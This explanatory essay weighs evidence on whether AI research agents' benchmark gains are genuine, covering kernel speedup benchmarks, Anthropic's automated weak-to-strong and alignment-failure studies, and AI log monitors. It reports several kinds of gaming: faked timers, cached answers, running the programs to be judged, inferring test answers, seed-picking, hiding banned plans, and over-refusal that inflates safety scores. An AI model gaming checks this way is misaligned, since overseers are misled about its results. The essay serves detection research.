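In many tricks, the run that produces the right answer is not the run that the tester times. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speedups of more than 1,000 times from kernels that could compute an answer once, save it, and return the saved copy in later runs. These kernels passed both the correctness and speed checks, but no single run both computed the answer and was fast. Both checks were flawed because they reused the same inputs.

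Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common tricks were:

- calculating with less precise numbers than the task required (259 submissions)
- replacing the functions that measure time (134)
- moving work to a queue that the timer did not watch (100)
- returning saved answers (67)

The testers now change the inputs and their memory addresses between runs, check that the timing functions are intact, and have an AI judge read the code. People review any kernel that might become a new baseline. The benchmark also bans a legitimate technique for running several queues of work at once, which restricts even kernels that don't game the tests. The 14.5% is the rate of flagging, so the true rate of gaming may differ.

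Other benchmarks test whether the submitted kernel did the work. *CANN Bench* (2026), for Ascend chips, credits speed only if the tester can observe the kernel running on the chip. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs kernels inside real AI frameworks, where a trick aimed at an isolated timer is less likely to work.

### Testing kernels inside training programs

The gaming rates of 55%, 39% and 32% in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* come from a test of this kind. In this September 2026 study, researchers at Weco AI let one agent rewrite another's code for eight days. They kept a rewrite only if it raised the second agent's score on hidden data. None of the tasks used to choose rewrites involved kernels.

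The researchers then had the original agent and two of its successors write kernels and optimise them for speed in isolation. They inserted the kernels into programs that train a language model and two kinds of image model. This made 38 combinations of kernel and program, and they averaged three runs of each. They counted it as gaming if a kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation and either lost more than half of that speedup in training or crashed.

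The rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations. If the combinations were independent, the 95% range for the overall fall of 24 percentage points would be roughly 2 to 45 points. The last agent also gamed less often than one that Weco's engineers had developed by hand (39%), but the difference is only three combinations and could easily be due to chance.

Like SpecBench's rule, this definition counts some honest failures as gaming, such as a kernel that crashes because the agent didn't anticipate a different input size. It can also miss gaming, because a kernel that quickly returns an old, wrong answer might keep its speedup in training. The fall from 55% to 32% could therefore reflect more robust code as well as less gaming. The researchers caution that the rates don't show which rewrites caused the change.

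### Explanations that convince people

A hardware limit is better evidence than an agent's explanation, because the agent can't change the limit but can often write a convincing explanation whether or not its gain is genuine. In the Weco study, the final agent patched a scoring script and described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". An agent trying to inflate its score could have written the same thing. The better evidence that the patch was a repair is that the script had a real fault, which made every test case fail whenever one did.

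*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how training affects this kind of persuasion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people, or software imitating them, would rate highly. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer and the argument for it, or ten minutes to judge a program.

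The table shows how often these evaluators approved wrong outputs. The last two columns give the highest possible likelihood ratio for an approval, which assumes that evaluators approved every correct output.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training | Maximum ratio before | Maximum ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
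| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The true ratios were probably lower. For the general reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, while the model's accuracy went from about 52% to 50%. If so, evaluators approved about 65% of correct answers before training and 74% after it. The likelihood ratio fell from about 1.4 to 1.05, so by the end an evaluator's approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. This estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues measured approval of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

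Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The software that scored the arguments was not given the stories. The model could therefore learn to sound right while having little chance of learning to be right. With the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy under the general reward rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared.

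Chandna and colleagues then reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not fully explain the gaming. This was a weak test, because accuracy can't fall much when a model is already guessing between two answers. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

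The 2024 ratios are best read as an example of what can happen when a model is rewarded for persuasion and has little chance of being right. A research agent stuck on a hard problem could be in a similar position.

### Counting plausibility once

A plausible mechanism can still be useful evidence if the evaluator judges it by the record of similar changes instead of by the agent's prose. Suppose an evaluator has audited 100 kernels, of which 50 were genuine and 50 gamed. Fusion, which combines two steps to avoid moving data back and forth, accounted for the speedup in 20 of the genuine kernels and appeared in 5 of the gamed ones. The evaluator can use this record in two ways:

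- As prior odds: among kernels with fusion, the odds of genuine gain are 20 to 5, or 4 to 1.
- As a likelihood ratio: the prior odds for all kernels are 1 to 1, and fusion has a ratio of (20/50)/(5/50) = 4, which again gives 4 to 1.

Both methods give an 80% probability of genuine gain. An evaluator who starts at 4 to 1 because fusion is plausible, and then multiplies by 4 for the same reason, counts that fact twice and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. The simplest rule is to put a mechanism's general plausibility in the prior odds and use the likelihood ratio only for new tests of what the mechanism predicts.

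One such test is an ablation, which removes a component to see whether the gain goes with it. Undoing the fusion should remove the speedup if fusion caused it, but the kernel should stay fast if it is returning saved answers. Suppose the gain disappears in 90% of genuine cases and 20% of gamed ones. If it disappears here, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, which raises the odds that the speedup is genuine from 4:1 to 18:1, or about 95%. The evaluator has to remove only the component that the agent credited. Removing the saved answers would also eliminate the speedup, but it would only show where the false gain came from.

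We can sometimes also predict the size of a gain from its mechanism. Two simple steps that each read and write the same amount of data make four transfers, while a kernel that fuses them makes two. If moving data takes nearly all the time, fusion can roughly double the speed. If an agent credits fusion for a 20-fold speedup, its explanation doesn't fit the result, even if it really fused the steps. Such predictions are stronger evidence if the agent commits to them in advance, for instance in a method description that it can't edit after seeing the results.

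The final Weco agent included a rule against picking lucky results, which marked down candidates whose scores were far from the median of the top group. When the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order. Without that test, an evaluator might reasonably have given the agent some credit for the rule, which is why even a sensible mechanism needs testing.

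## AI agents researching weak-to-strong supervision

Methods for training AI models have no performance limit comparable to the one a chip puts on a kernel's speed. Researchers also want these methods to work on models and tasks they haven't tried yet. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents looked for new training methods. The agents' best idea scored very well on the data they used to find it, but tests of several ideas elsewhere gave mixed results.

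The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with labels from a less capable one. It is an analogy for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying that problem with two language models, where a small one stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the superhuman system. They hoped that the larger model had already learned most of what it needed, so that training on flawed labels could bring out that knowledge without teaching it the flaws.

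### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measured success in three steps:

1. Train the weak model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Train the strong model on labels produced by the weak model and measure its accuracy.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak model to the ceiling that the strong model covers:

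PGR = (strong model's accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 70% with weak labels, the PGR is 0.5. If the strong model does worse than the weak model, the PGR is negative. The ceiling is less firm than a chip's speed limit, because it comes from one particular way of training on correct labels and a better way might beat it, so a PGR close to 1 is not suspicious in itself.

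PGR can make small differences look large. One percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to PGR when the gap is 20 points but 0.25 when the gap is 4 points.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher, they typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions. But no method worked in every setting, and results were particularly poor for predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

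### Nine agents and a chat dataset

Anthropic's agents worked on a similar task, predicting which of two chat responses is better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work, each with a different and deliberately vague starting direction. The agents devised and ran their own experiments and shared findings and code. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

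Part of the chat test came from the datasets that supplied the training examples, and part came from two other datasets. The agents had no access to the answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so the test was not strictly held out. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it was essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods before testing the chosen one on other data.

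A score of 0.97 shows that the agents found something, but it is much weaker evidence of what they found, because they kept working until the score was high. They could have reached it with a method that works in general, with one that happens to suit these models and this dataset, or by gaming the test.

### Honest gains that stay local

The second possibility, an honest but local method, should be a separate hypothesis in the calculation. Such a method uses the weak labels and the strong model's knowledge without exploiting a flaw in the test, but it works only on the models and data where the agents found it. Its gain is genuine if the goal is to train this Qwen model on chat data, but it isn't progress on weak-to-strong supervision in general.

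Earlier research suggests that such methods are common. EleutherAI, a research group, used the same weak Qwen model with a different strong one and tried several changes to the training. Rewarding confidence helped on 16 of 21 datasets, which its researchers considered only weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset. Some other changes did badly on many datasets but occasionally beat ordinary weak-to-strong training. The results varied between datasets even though no one had gamed the tests.

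An evaluator who ignores this possibility will mistake evidence against general improvement for evidence of gaming. Suppose an idea fails to transfer to a new task, and the probabilities are as follows:

| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of failing to transfer | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Honest but local | 40% | 80% | 54% |
| Gaming | 30% | 80% | 41% |

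If the evaluator considered only general improvement and gaming, at even odds, they would put the probability of gaming at 89% after the failure. With all three explanations, that probability is 41%, and an honest local method is more likely than gaming, with the odds still at 4 to 3.

The evaluator could separate them with a different test, which keeps the models and the type of data the same but removes the suspected shortcut. If honest local methods keep their gain 80% of the time and gamed ones 10% of the time, a gain that remains has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the honest explanation. The odds go from 4:3 to 32:3, or nearly 11 to 1. For this to work, though, someone has to suspect the right shortcut.

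### Two ideas on mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues took two ideas that the agents had found on chat and applied them to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether programs were. They adjusted numerical settings for each task but did not change the methods. The company's news page, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the results:

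| Idea | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The 0.47 is only half the best idea's score on chat, but it is about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on code.

For the best idea, this is fairly strong evidence against gaming of the chat test, because a lucky run or a quirk of the chat data should help little on mathematics. As an illustration, the starting probabilities could be 20% for general improvement, 40% for an honest local method and 40% for gaming. If their respective chances of beating the human-tuned methods on both new tasks were 70%, 15% and 5%, the result would raise the probability of general improvement to 64% and lower the other two to 27% and 9%.

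"General" has a limited meaning here, because every test used the same two Qwen models. The new tasks also turned out to contain shortcuts of their own. The agents developed the two ideas on chat, so the ideas weren't selected for exploiting those shortcuts, but a method could still have benefited from the shortcuts by accident.

The second idea's failure on code is what we'd expect from a genuine method that works only in some domains. According to Wen and colleagues, the idea relies heavily on the answers the strong model gives before any training, and those are much worse on code than on mathematics. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it can be tested. If it is right, the idea should start to work on code when the strong model's initial answers are better.

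### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system and a dataset of chat preferences. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The two accounts of this trial differ on which idea it tested. Anthropic's news page describes the idea as the agents' "most effective method", which would be the one that scored 0.97. The researchers' post describes it as one of the top-performing ideas, a method that scored 0.78 on chat. The post is more likely to be right, because it names the method and explains in detail what went wrong. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* combined the two accounts and reported that the best method had gained 0.5 points.

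If the post is right, the 0.97 idea never had a production trial. Suppose a null result in such a trial has a probability of 40% for a general method, 90% for an honest local one and 95% for a gamed one. An evaluator who mistook the Sonnet result for a trial of the 0.97 idea would cut its probability of being a general improvement from 64% to 43%. A smaller cut might be reasonable, since the same agents found both ideas on the same data.

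It is also unclear which idea was the second of the two tested on mathematics and code. The news page calls the two ideas the highest-performing, while the post calls them "representative" and names neither. The 0.78 method fits the description of the second idea because it too depends on the strong model's initial opinions. However, another idea scored 0.93 on chat, so the 0.78 method can't have been the second best. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the same idea failed on code and on Sonnet 4 shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios for the two failures.

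The 0.78 method itself applies Bayes' theorem. Its prior is the strong model's prediction, before training, of which response is better. It treats the weak model's label as evidence and estimates how reliable that label is from features such as the weak model's confidence. The strong model trains on the resulting probabilities, and its improved predictions help re-estimate the weak model's reliability in a second round.

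On Sonnet 4's data, the initial opinions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those opinions badly, because they asked only for an answer of A or B, with no reasoning beforehand.

A general method could easily fail a trial like this, so the null result is only moderate evidence against general improvement. It is almost no evidence about gaming, because the likelihood ratio between an honest local method and a gamed one is 0.90/0.95 on the figures above, which is very nearly 1. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A larger model need not be the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that methods from later agents carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

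We also can't compare a gain of 0.5 points directly with a PGR of 0.78, because PGR depends on how much training on correct labels would have gained. Half a point is a PGR of 0.025 if that training would have gained 20 points, but 0.25 if it would have gained only 2. The second figure is slightly more than the human researchers managed on chat.

### How agents gamed the scores

Wen and colleagues had the agents search for ideas on chat because the other two tasks were easier to game. The agents gamed them in several ways:

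- They used patterns in the data. On mathematics, the commonest answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, they could group programs by the language model that had written them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others.
- They ran the programs they were supposed to judge.
- They worked out some of the test's answers from the scoring system's responses.
- They repeatedly picked the luckiest random seed.

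The pattern in the code data seems to have been a side effect of collecting programs from many language models, which the researchers did so that agents couldn't exploit the style of any one model. With this mix, the agents could try to distinguish programs by which model had written them.

Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the gaming methods, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones. Checking the remaining ideas for known kinds of gaming therefore can't fully rule out gaming.

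Running the programs would pass a transfer test on almost any set of programs, because it does find out which ones work. But it doesn't help with the real goal of training a model when nobody can check the answers. To notice this, an evaluator would have to read the method or try it on a task like chat, where there is nothing to run.

### When the new test contains the old shortcut

Ideas that exploited patterns in the data also passed the out-of-distribution tests, which used data chosen to differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues had built one for each task, with mathematics problems from a different source and harder code problems.

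The tests had left the shortcut in place and changed something else. A harder programming problem still comes with solutions by several language models, and some of those models are still right more often than others. BaitBench's hidden tests removed the planted shortcut, so its likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the evidence for genuine improvement here.

A small example shows how quickly a shared shortcut weakens a transfer test. Suppose genuine gains pass the test 80% of the time. Each gamed result relies on one shortcut. If the new data lack that shortcut, the result passes 5% of the time, and if they contain it, the result passes 80% of the time, just like a genuine one. The chance that a gamed result passes depends on *s*, the share of gamed results whose shortcut also exists in the new data:

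P(pass | gamed) = 0.80 × *s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*)

| Share of gamed results whose shortcut still works | Gamed results that pass | Likelihood ratio for a pass | Probability of genuine gain after a pass, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 16 | 94% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 6.4 | 86% |
| 25% | 24% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 75% | 61% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

Most of the fall in a passed test's likelihood ratio happens at low overlap. The ratio drops from 16 to 6.4 when only a tenth of gamed results keep their shortcut. A failed test loses less of its strength as evidence. It favours gaming by 4.75 to 1 with no overlap and by 2.9 to 1 with 50% overlap.

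A second transfer test may not help much. At 50% overlap, passing one test has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Passing a second raises the ratio to only 2.0 if that test contains the same shortcuts as the first, but to 3.5 if its shortcuts are unrelated. This supports the researchers' advice to let agents work on several domains and judge their ideas on entirely new datasets, as long as the new datasets come from a different source.

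Overlap of this kind is common in machine learning. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits leading out-of-distribution tests and finds that most do not seem to disrupt the shortcuts they are supposed to expose. On these tests, models that score higher on the original data also score higher on the new data. If the new data penalised shortcuts, some of the top models should have dropped in the ranking.

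*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem for models that answer questions about a text. It ranked the models by their scores on each of five outside datasets, and again by how little they relied on known shortcuts. The correlation between the rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation) ranged from 0.09 for one dataset to about 0.8 for the best two. Ignoring ties, 0.09 means the dataset put two models in the right order about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. An ordinary test on the original dataset had a correlation of 0.70, which means it put two models in the right order 85% of the time.

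It was also hard to guess which datasets would make good tests. A model trained on TriviaQA, one of the two best test datasets, relied on the shortcuts almost five times as heavily as a model trained on the original data. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a dataset exposed shortcuts and how well it trained models to avoid them. An evaluator is better off measuring a test's quality than judging it by its source. The disqualified entries in Anthropic's study would help here, because the share of them that pass a proposed transfer test estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

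The average score on a transfer test can hide a shortcut that fails on part of the test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard tests for groups of examples on which models that scored better on the original data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test. Suppose a shortcut works on 60% of a new test's questions. A gamed program that gets 90% of those right and 50% of the others scores 74% overall, the same as a genuinely improved program that gets 74% right on both kinds. Researchers could distinguish the two programs only by scoring each kind of question separately.

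Testing on ever more distant data is not enough, because honest methods that work only locally fail there too. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. For code, researchers could keep the same models and problems but select the programs so that each language model's solutions are right half the time. An idea that loses its gain on this test was probably exploiting which model wrote each program. If it keeps its gain there but fails on a new type of task, it was more likely honest but local.

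## AI agents reducing ten alignment failures

In the weak-to-strong study, the agents optimised a single score, and the researchers tested only a few of the resulting ideas elsewhere. In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the winning methods in several more ways. They gave agents ten alignment failures to reduce. These are behaviours that developers don't want in a model, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise).

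For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The rules banned training on test questions and copying answers from a stronger model. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

### Six layers of evidence

- Several benchmarks: three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents tried to raise all of them.
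- A hidden benchmark: one more benchmark measured the same failure, and the agents never saw it.
- Capability limits: the scoring system rejected a method if the trained model became clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.
- Audits: Petri, an automated tool, held conversations of one, three and five turns with the trained model and tried to provoke the failure.
- Larger models: the researchers also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
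- Frozen descriptions: the agent described its method and its reasons before training, and could not edit the description after seeing the score.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero, even if it does well on the others. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was about 26%, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

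According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains persisted on the larger models.

The agents also outscored 28 safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the failures but could not revise them after seeing results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, closed 85% of the gap, while the average proposal from six researchers closed 20%. The agents' figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of about 150 scored methods.

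### Why several benchmarks are harder to game than one

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents optimise only one benchmark. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised for. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on one of them. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the winning methods' average change on the scores they had not been optimised for was close to zero.

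A method this narrow may be a genuine local fix rather than a deliberate trick, but it doesn't reduce the failure in general. Requiring gains on several benchmarks prevents most such methods from winning.

An evaluator who looks only at the winning method learns almost nothing from its improvement on every scored benchmark, because a method that failed on one would have scored zero and could not have won. The evaluator can count the requirement to improve every benchmark as a lower base rate of gaming among winners or as a likelihood ratio for a newly proposed method, but not as both.

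Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence of genuine improvement when more of the gamed methods exploit a flaw that all the benchmarks share. Suppose a method has raised the score on one benchmark, and we check whether it raises the scores on others. Assume that genuine improvements raise each of the other scores 90% of the time. Assume also that 90% of gamed methods exploit a quirk of the first benchmark and raise each of the other scores only 20% of the time. The remaining 10% exploit a shared flaw and raise the other scores as often as genuine improvements do.

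| Other benchmarks that also rise | Ratio if we multiply | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 37 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 123 | 9.8 |

The true likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many benchmark scores rise, because a tenth of gamed methods pass all the benchmarks as easily as genuine ones do. After the second or third benchmark, looking for the shared flaw is more useful than adding another benchmark of the same kind.

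### What the benchmarks still share

One shared flaw is that a model can look safer by refusing more requests. In the jailbreak experiment, the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

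Refusal can raise many measures at once. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used Petri to score it on ten kinds of harm, including deception, self-harm and harassment. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 and beat the best acceptable one, which got 21.6, on nine of the ten measures. The researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. An evaluator who saw only the ten safety scores would have found strong agreement in favour of the wrong model. The researchers caught the problem because they had expected it and measured refusals separately, which they could not have done for a flaw that raised many scores but that nobody had thought of.

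Some of the benchmarks are also closely related. All three scored benchmarks for deception are parts of one test, MASK. The hidden benchmark for power seeking consists of new games from a collection that the agents had already optimised against. It can expose a method that works only on particular games, but not one that exploits how the collection scores its games.

Petri overlaps less with the benchmarks, because it invents new scenarios and the researchers did not use it to select methods in the main study. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the conversations, and the agents and the program that approved their code were also versions of Claude. If Claude models tend to overlook the same kind of bad answer, several of these steps could fail together. Human ratings of a sample of the audits would help test this.

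### How much the hidden benchmark and the audits add

A method with no effect would still beat the untrained model about half the time, because scores are noisy. A win on the hidden benchmark, ignoring its size, therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 2 in favour of a real effect. Ten wins out of ten are much stronger evidence about the group, since this would happen only about 1 time in 1,000 if none of the methods worked. But if two of the ten had no effect, both would still win a quarter of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence that most of the methods do something useful, but fairly weak evidence about any particular one unless its gain was large.

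The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models. The benchmark therefore served as a validation set for those methods, so Petri is the cleaner test.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
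|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The deception method near the bottom had an overall score above zero, which required improving every scored benchmark. Yet the audit found it significantly worse than the untrained model, so small gains on all the benchmarks can evidently occur alongside more deception.

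Models trained with the winning methods were safer than the untrained models but hardly safer than those trained with mid-ranked methods. The winners' additional benchmark gain over the mid-ranked methods may be specific to the benchmarks, or the audits, with 100 conversations per method, may have been too small to detect further improvement. An evaluator could reasonably accept that the winning methods help while doubting that they are much better than the mid-ranked ones.

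Benchmark and audit results differed more sharply in a further experiment, in which agents could test only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the best of these ideas outscored the best ordinary method on the benchmarks, but in the audit it was only slightly better than the untrained model.

### A capability limit that allows large losses

The capability tests have 200 or 300 questions each. A method fails only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lies entirely below the interval for the untrained model's score. The observed drop must therefore exceed half the width of one interval plus half the width of the other.

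For a model that answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, half the width of the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 6.8 percentage points. A drop must exceed the full width, about 13.6 points, to be caught. With 300 questions, it must exceed about 11 points. Chen and colleagues report that their limit misses drops of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. A true loss equal to the limit would still be missed about half the time, because the measured loss would often be smaller.

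An ordinary test of the difference between the two scores would detect drops above 9.6 points with the same 200 questions. The researchers would have needed about 1,500 questions to detect a 5-point drop under the rule they used.

Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12.0 points for five of them. The method for reducing reward hacking also lost 10 points on arithmetic. Each drop was small enough to pass, but ten falls out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. The results are not fully independent, because some failures shared an untrained baseline model, but they involve five different models. Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

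The loss could also account for some of the safety gain. A model that is worse at following instructions may be less likely to follow a malicious one, and two of the five largest losses were for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The researchers could test this by comparing the trained model with one that follows instructions equally badly but had no safety training.

### What the frozen descriptions can prove

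The agents described each method before training, so they could not invent a reason for its success afterwards. An AI monitor also compared each description with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This makes the descriptions more reliable records of what the agents did, but they are still weak evidence that a gain is genuine, because the agents also wrote plausible rationales for the methods that failed.

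Chen and colleagues tested one mechanism by restricting what the agents could try. On sycophancy, agents limited to standard training on example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap with public data and 4.5% with data they designed themselves. When agents designing their own data could also train a model to match the probabilities produced by a copy of itself, the figure rose from 4.5% to 18.7%. Agents with no restrictions reached 26.4%. The added technique therefore seems to drive the score, although each figure comes from a single run. But the researchers measured these gains only on the scored benchmarks, so even if the technique explains the higher score, the model may not have become less sycophantic.

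### The likelihood ratio of a clean search

The last of the four common signs is that people or programs look for gaming and find none. A genuine result gets through a search without a flag unless there is a false alarm, and a gamed one gets through if the search misses it. The likelihood ratio for a clean search is therefore:

(1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − sensitivity)

| Sensitivity | Ratio with 5% false alarms | Ratio with 20% false alarms |
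|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 19 | 16 |

Sensitivity matters much more than the false-alarm rate here. Halving the share of gaming that the search misses doubles the likelihood ratio, so raising sensitivity by a given number of percentage points increases the ratio more when the search is already good.

### How well AI monitors read research logs

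HackBench, the second part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, measures how much of the gaming in its 169 logs an AI monitor can find. A typical log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is gaming. A monitor reads the whole log and lists the commands it considers gaming. The table shows averages across the logs for five of the eight monitors.

| Monitor | Share of gaming commands found | Share of flagged commands that were gaming |
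|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 54.8% |
| Muse Wonder | 65.0% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.6% | 58.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.0% | 37.4% |

Some gaming is hard to recognise without understanding the task, because it doesn't require any command that looks suspicious by itself. One task rewards an agent for making a language model respond faster but doesn't check the responses. An agent could raise the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens (fragments of text) per second by returning dummy text. In another task, a simulated robot that is supposed to hop forward can collect about 1,000 points per attempt by standing still.

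These figures count commands, but calculating the likelihood ratio for a clean search requires the share of gamed logs in which the monitor flags anything. That share is at least the average share of gaming commands found, because finding even half of the gaming commands in a log means the log is flagged. Claude Opus 4.8 would therefore flag at least 54.6% of these logs.

HackBench has no honest logs, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest logs that are flagged. If Opus 4.8 flags 55% of gamed logs, a clean result favors genuine improvement over gaming by a likelihood ratio of 2.1 when the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 1.3 when it is 40%. The higher rate is plausible because about four in ten of the commands it flagged were innocent.

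The way the researchers collected the logs may also overstate how well monitors perform. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for natural examples, so gaming that Sol could not recognise never entered the benchmark. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked whether the examples the researchers had inserted counted as gaming, and people settled disagreements. Both steps probably removed some of the cases that are hardest for AI monitors.

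### Thirty-nine confirmed attempts

In the ten-failures study, a monitor divided each agent's log into chunks and rated each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. A single rating of 4 or more flagged the whole log, which makes false alarms likely in long logs. If each honest chunk had a 1% chance of a high rating, a log of 50 chunks would have a 39% chance of being flagged. Opus 4.8 then read the flagged logs in full and confirmed or dismissed the suspicion, which removes false alarms but can't recover anything the monitor missed.

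Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent reran the same training hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan (some cases fit more than one category). One of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and none became a reported method.

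If all 39 confirmations are correct, the rate of attempts is at least 2.4%. With no false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen correction divides the flagged rate by the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Estimated attempts | Rate among all methods | Rate among methods without a confirmed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 41 | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 65 | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 195 | 12% | 10% |
| 5% | 780 | 49% | 47% |

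An evaluator who multiplies by the ratio for a clean search should start from the corrected base rate of 4.1%, not from 2.4%. At 60% sensitivity, starting from 2.4% would put the chance that an unflagged method involved cheating at about 1%, whereas the table gives 1.7%.

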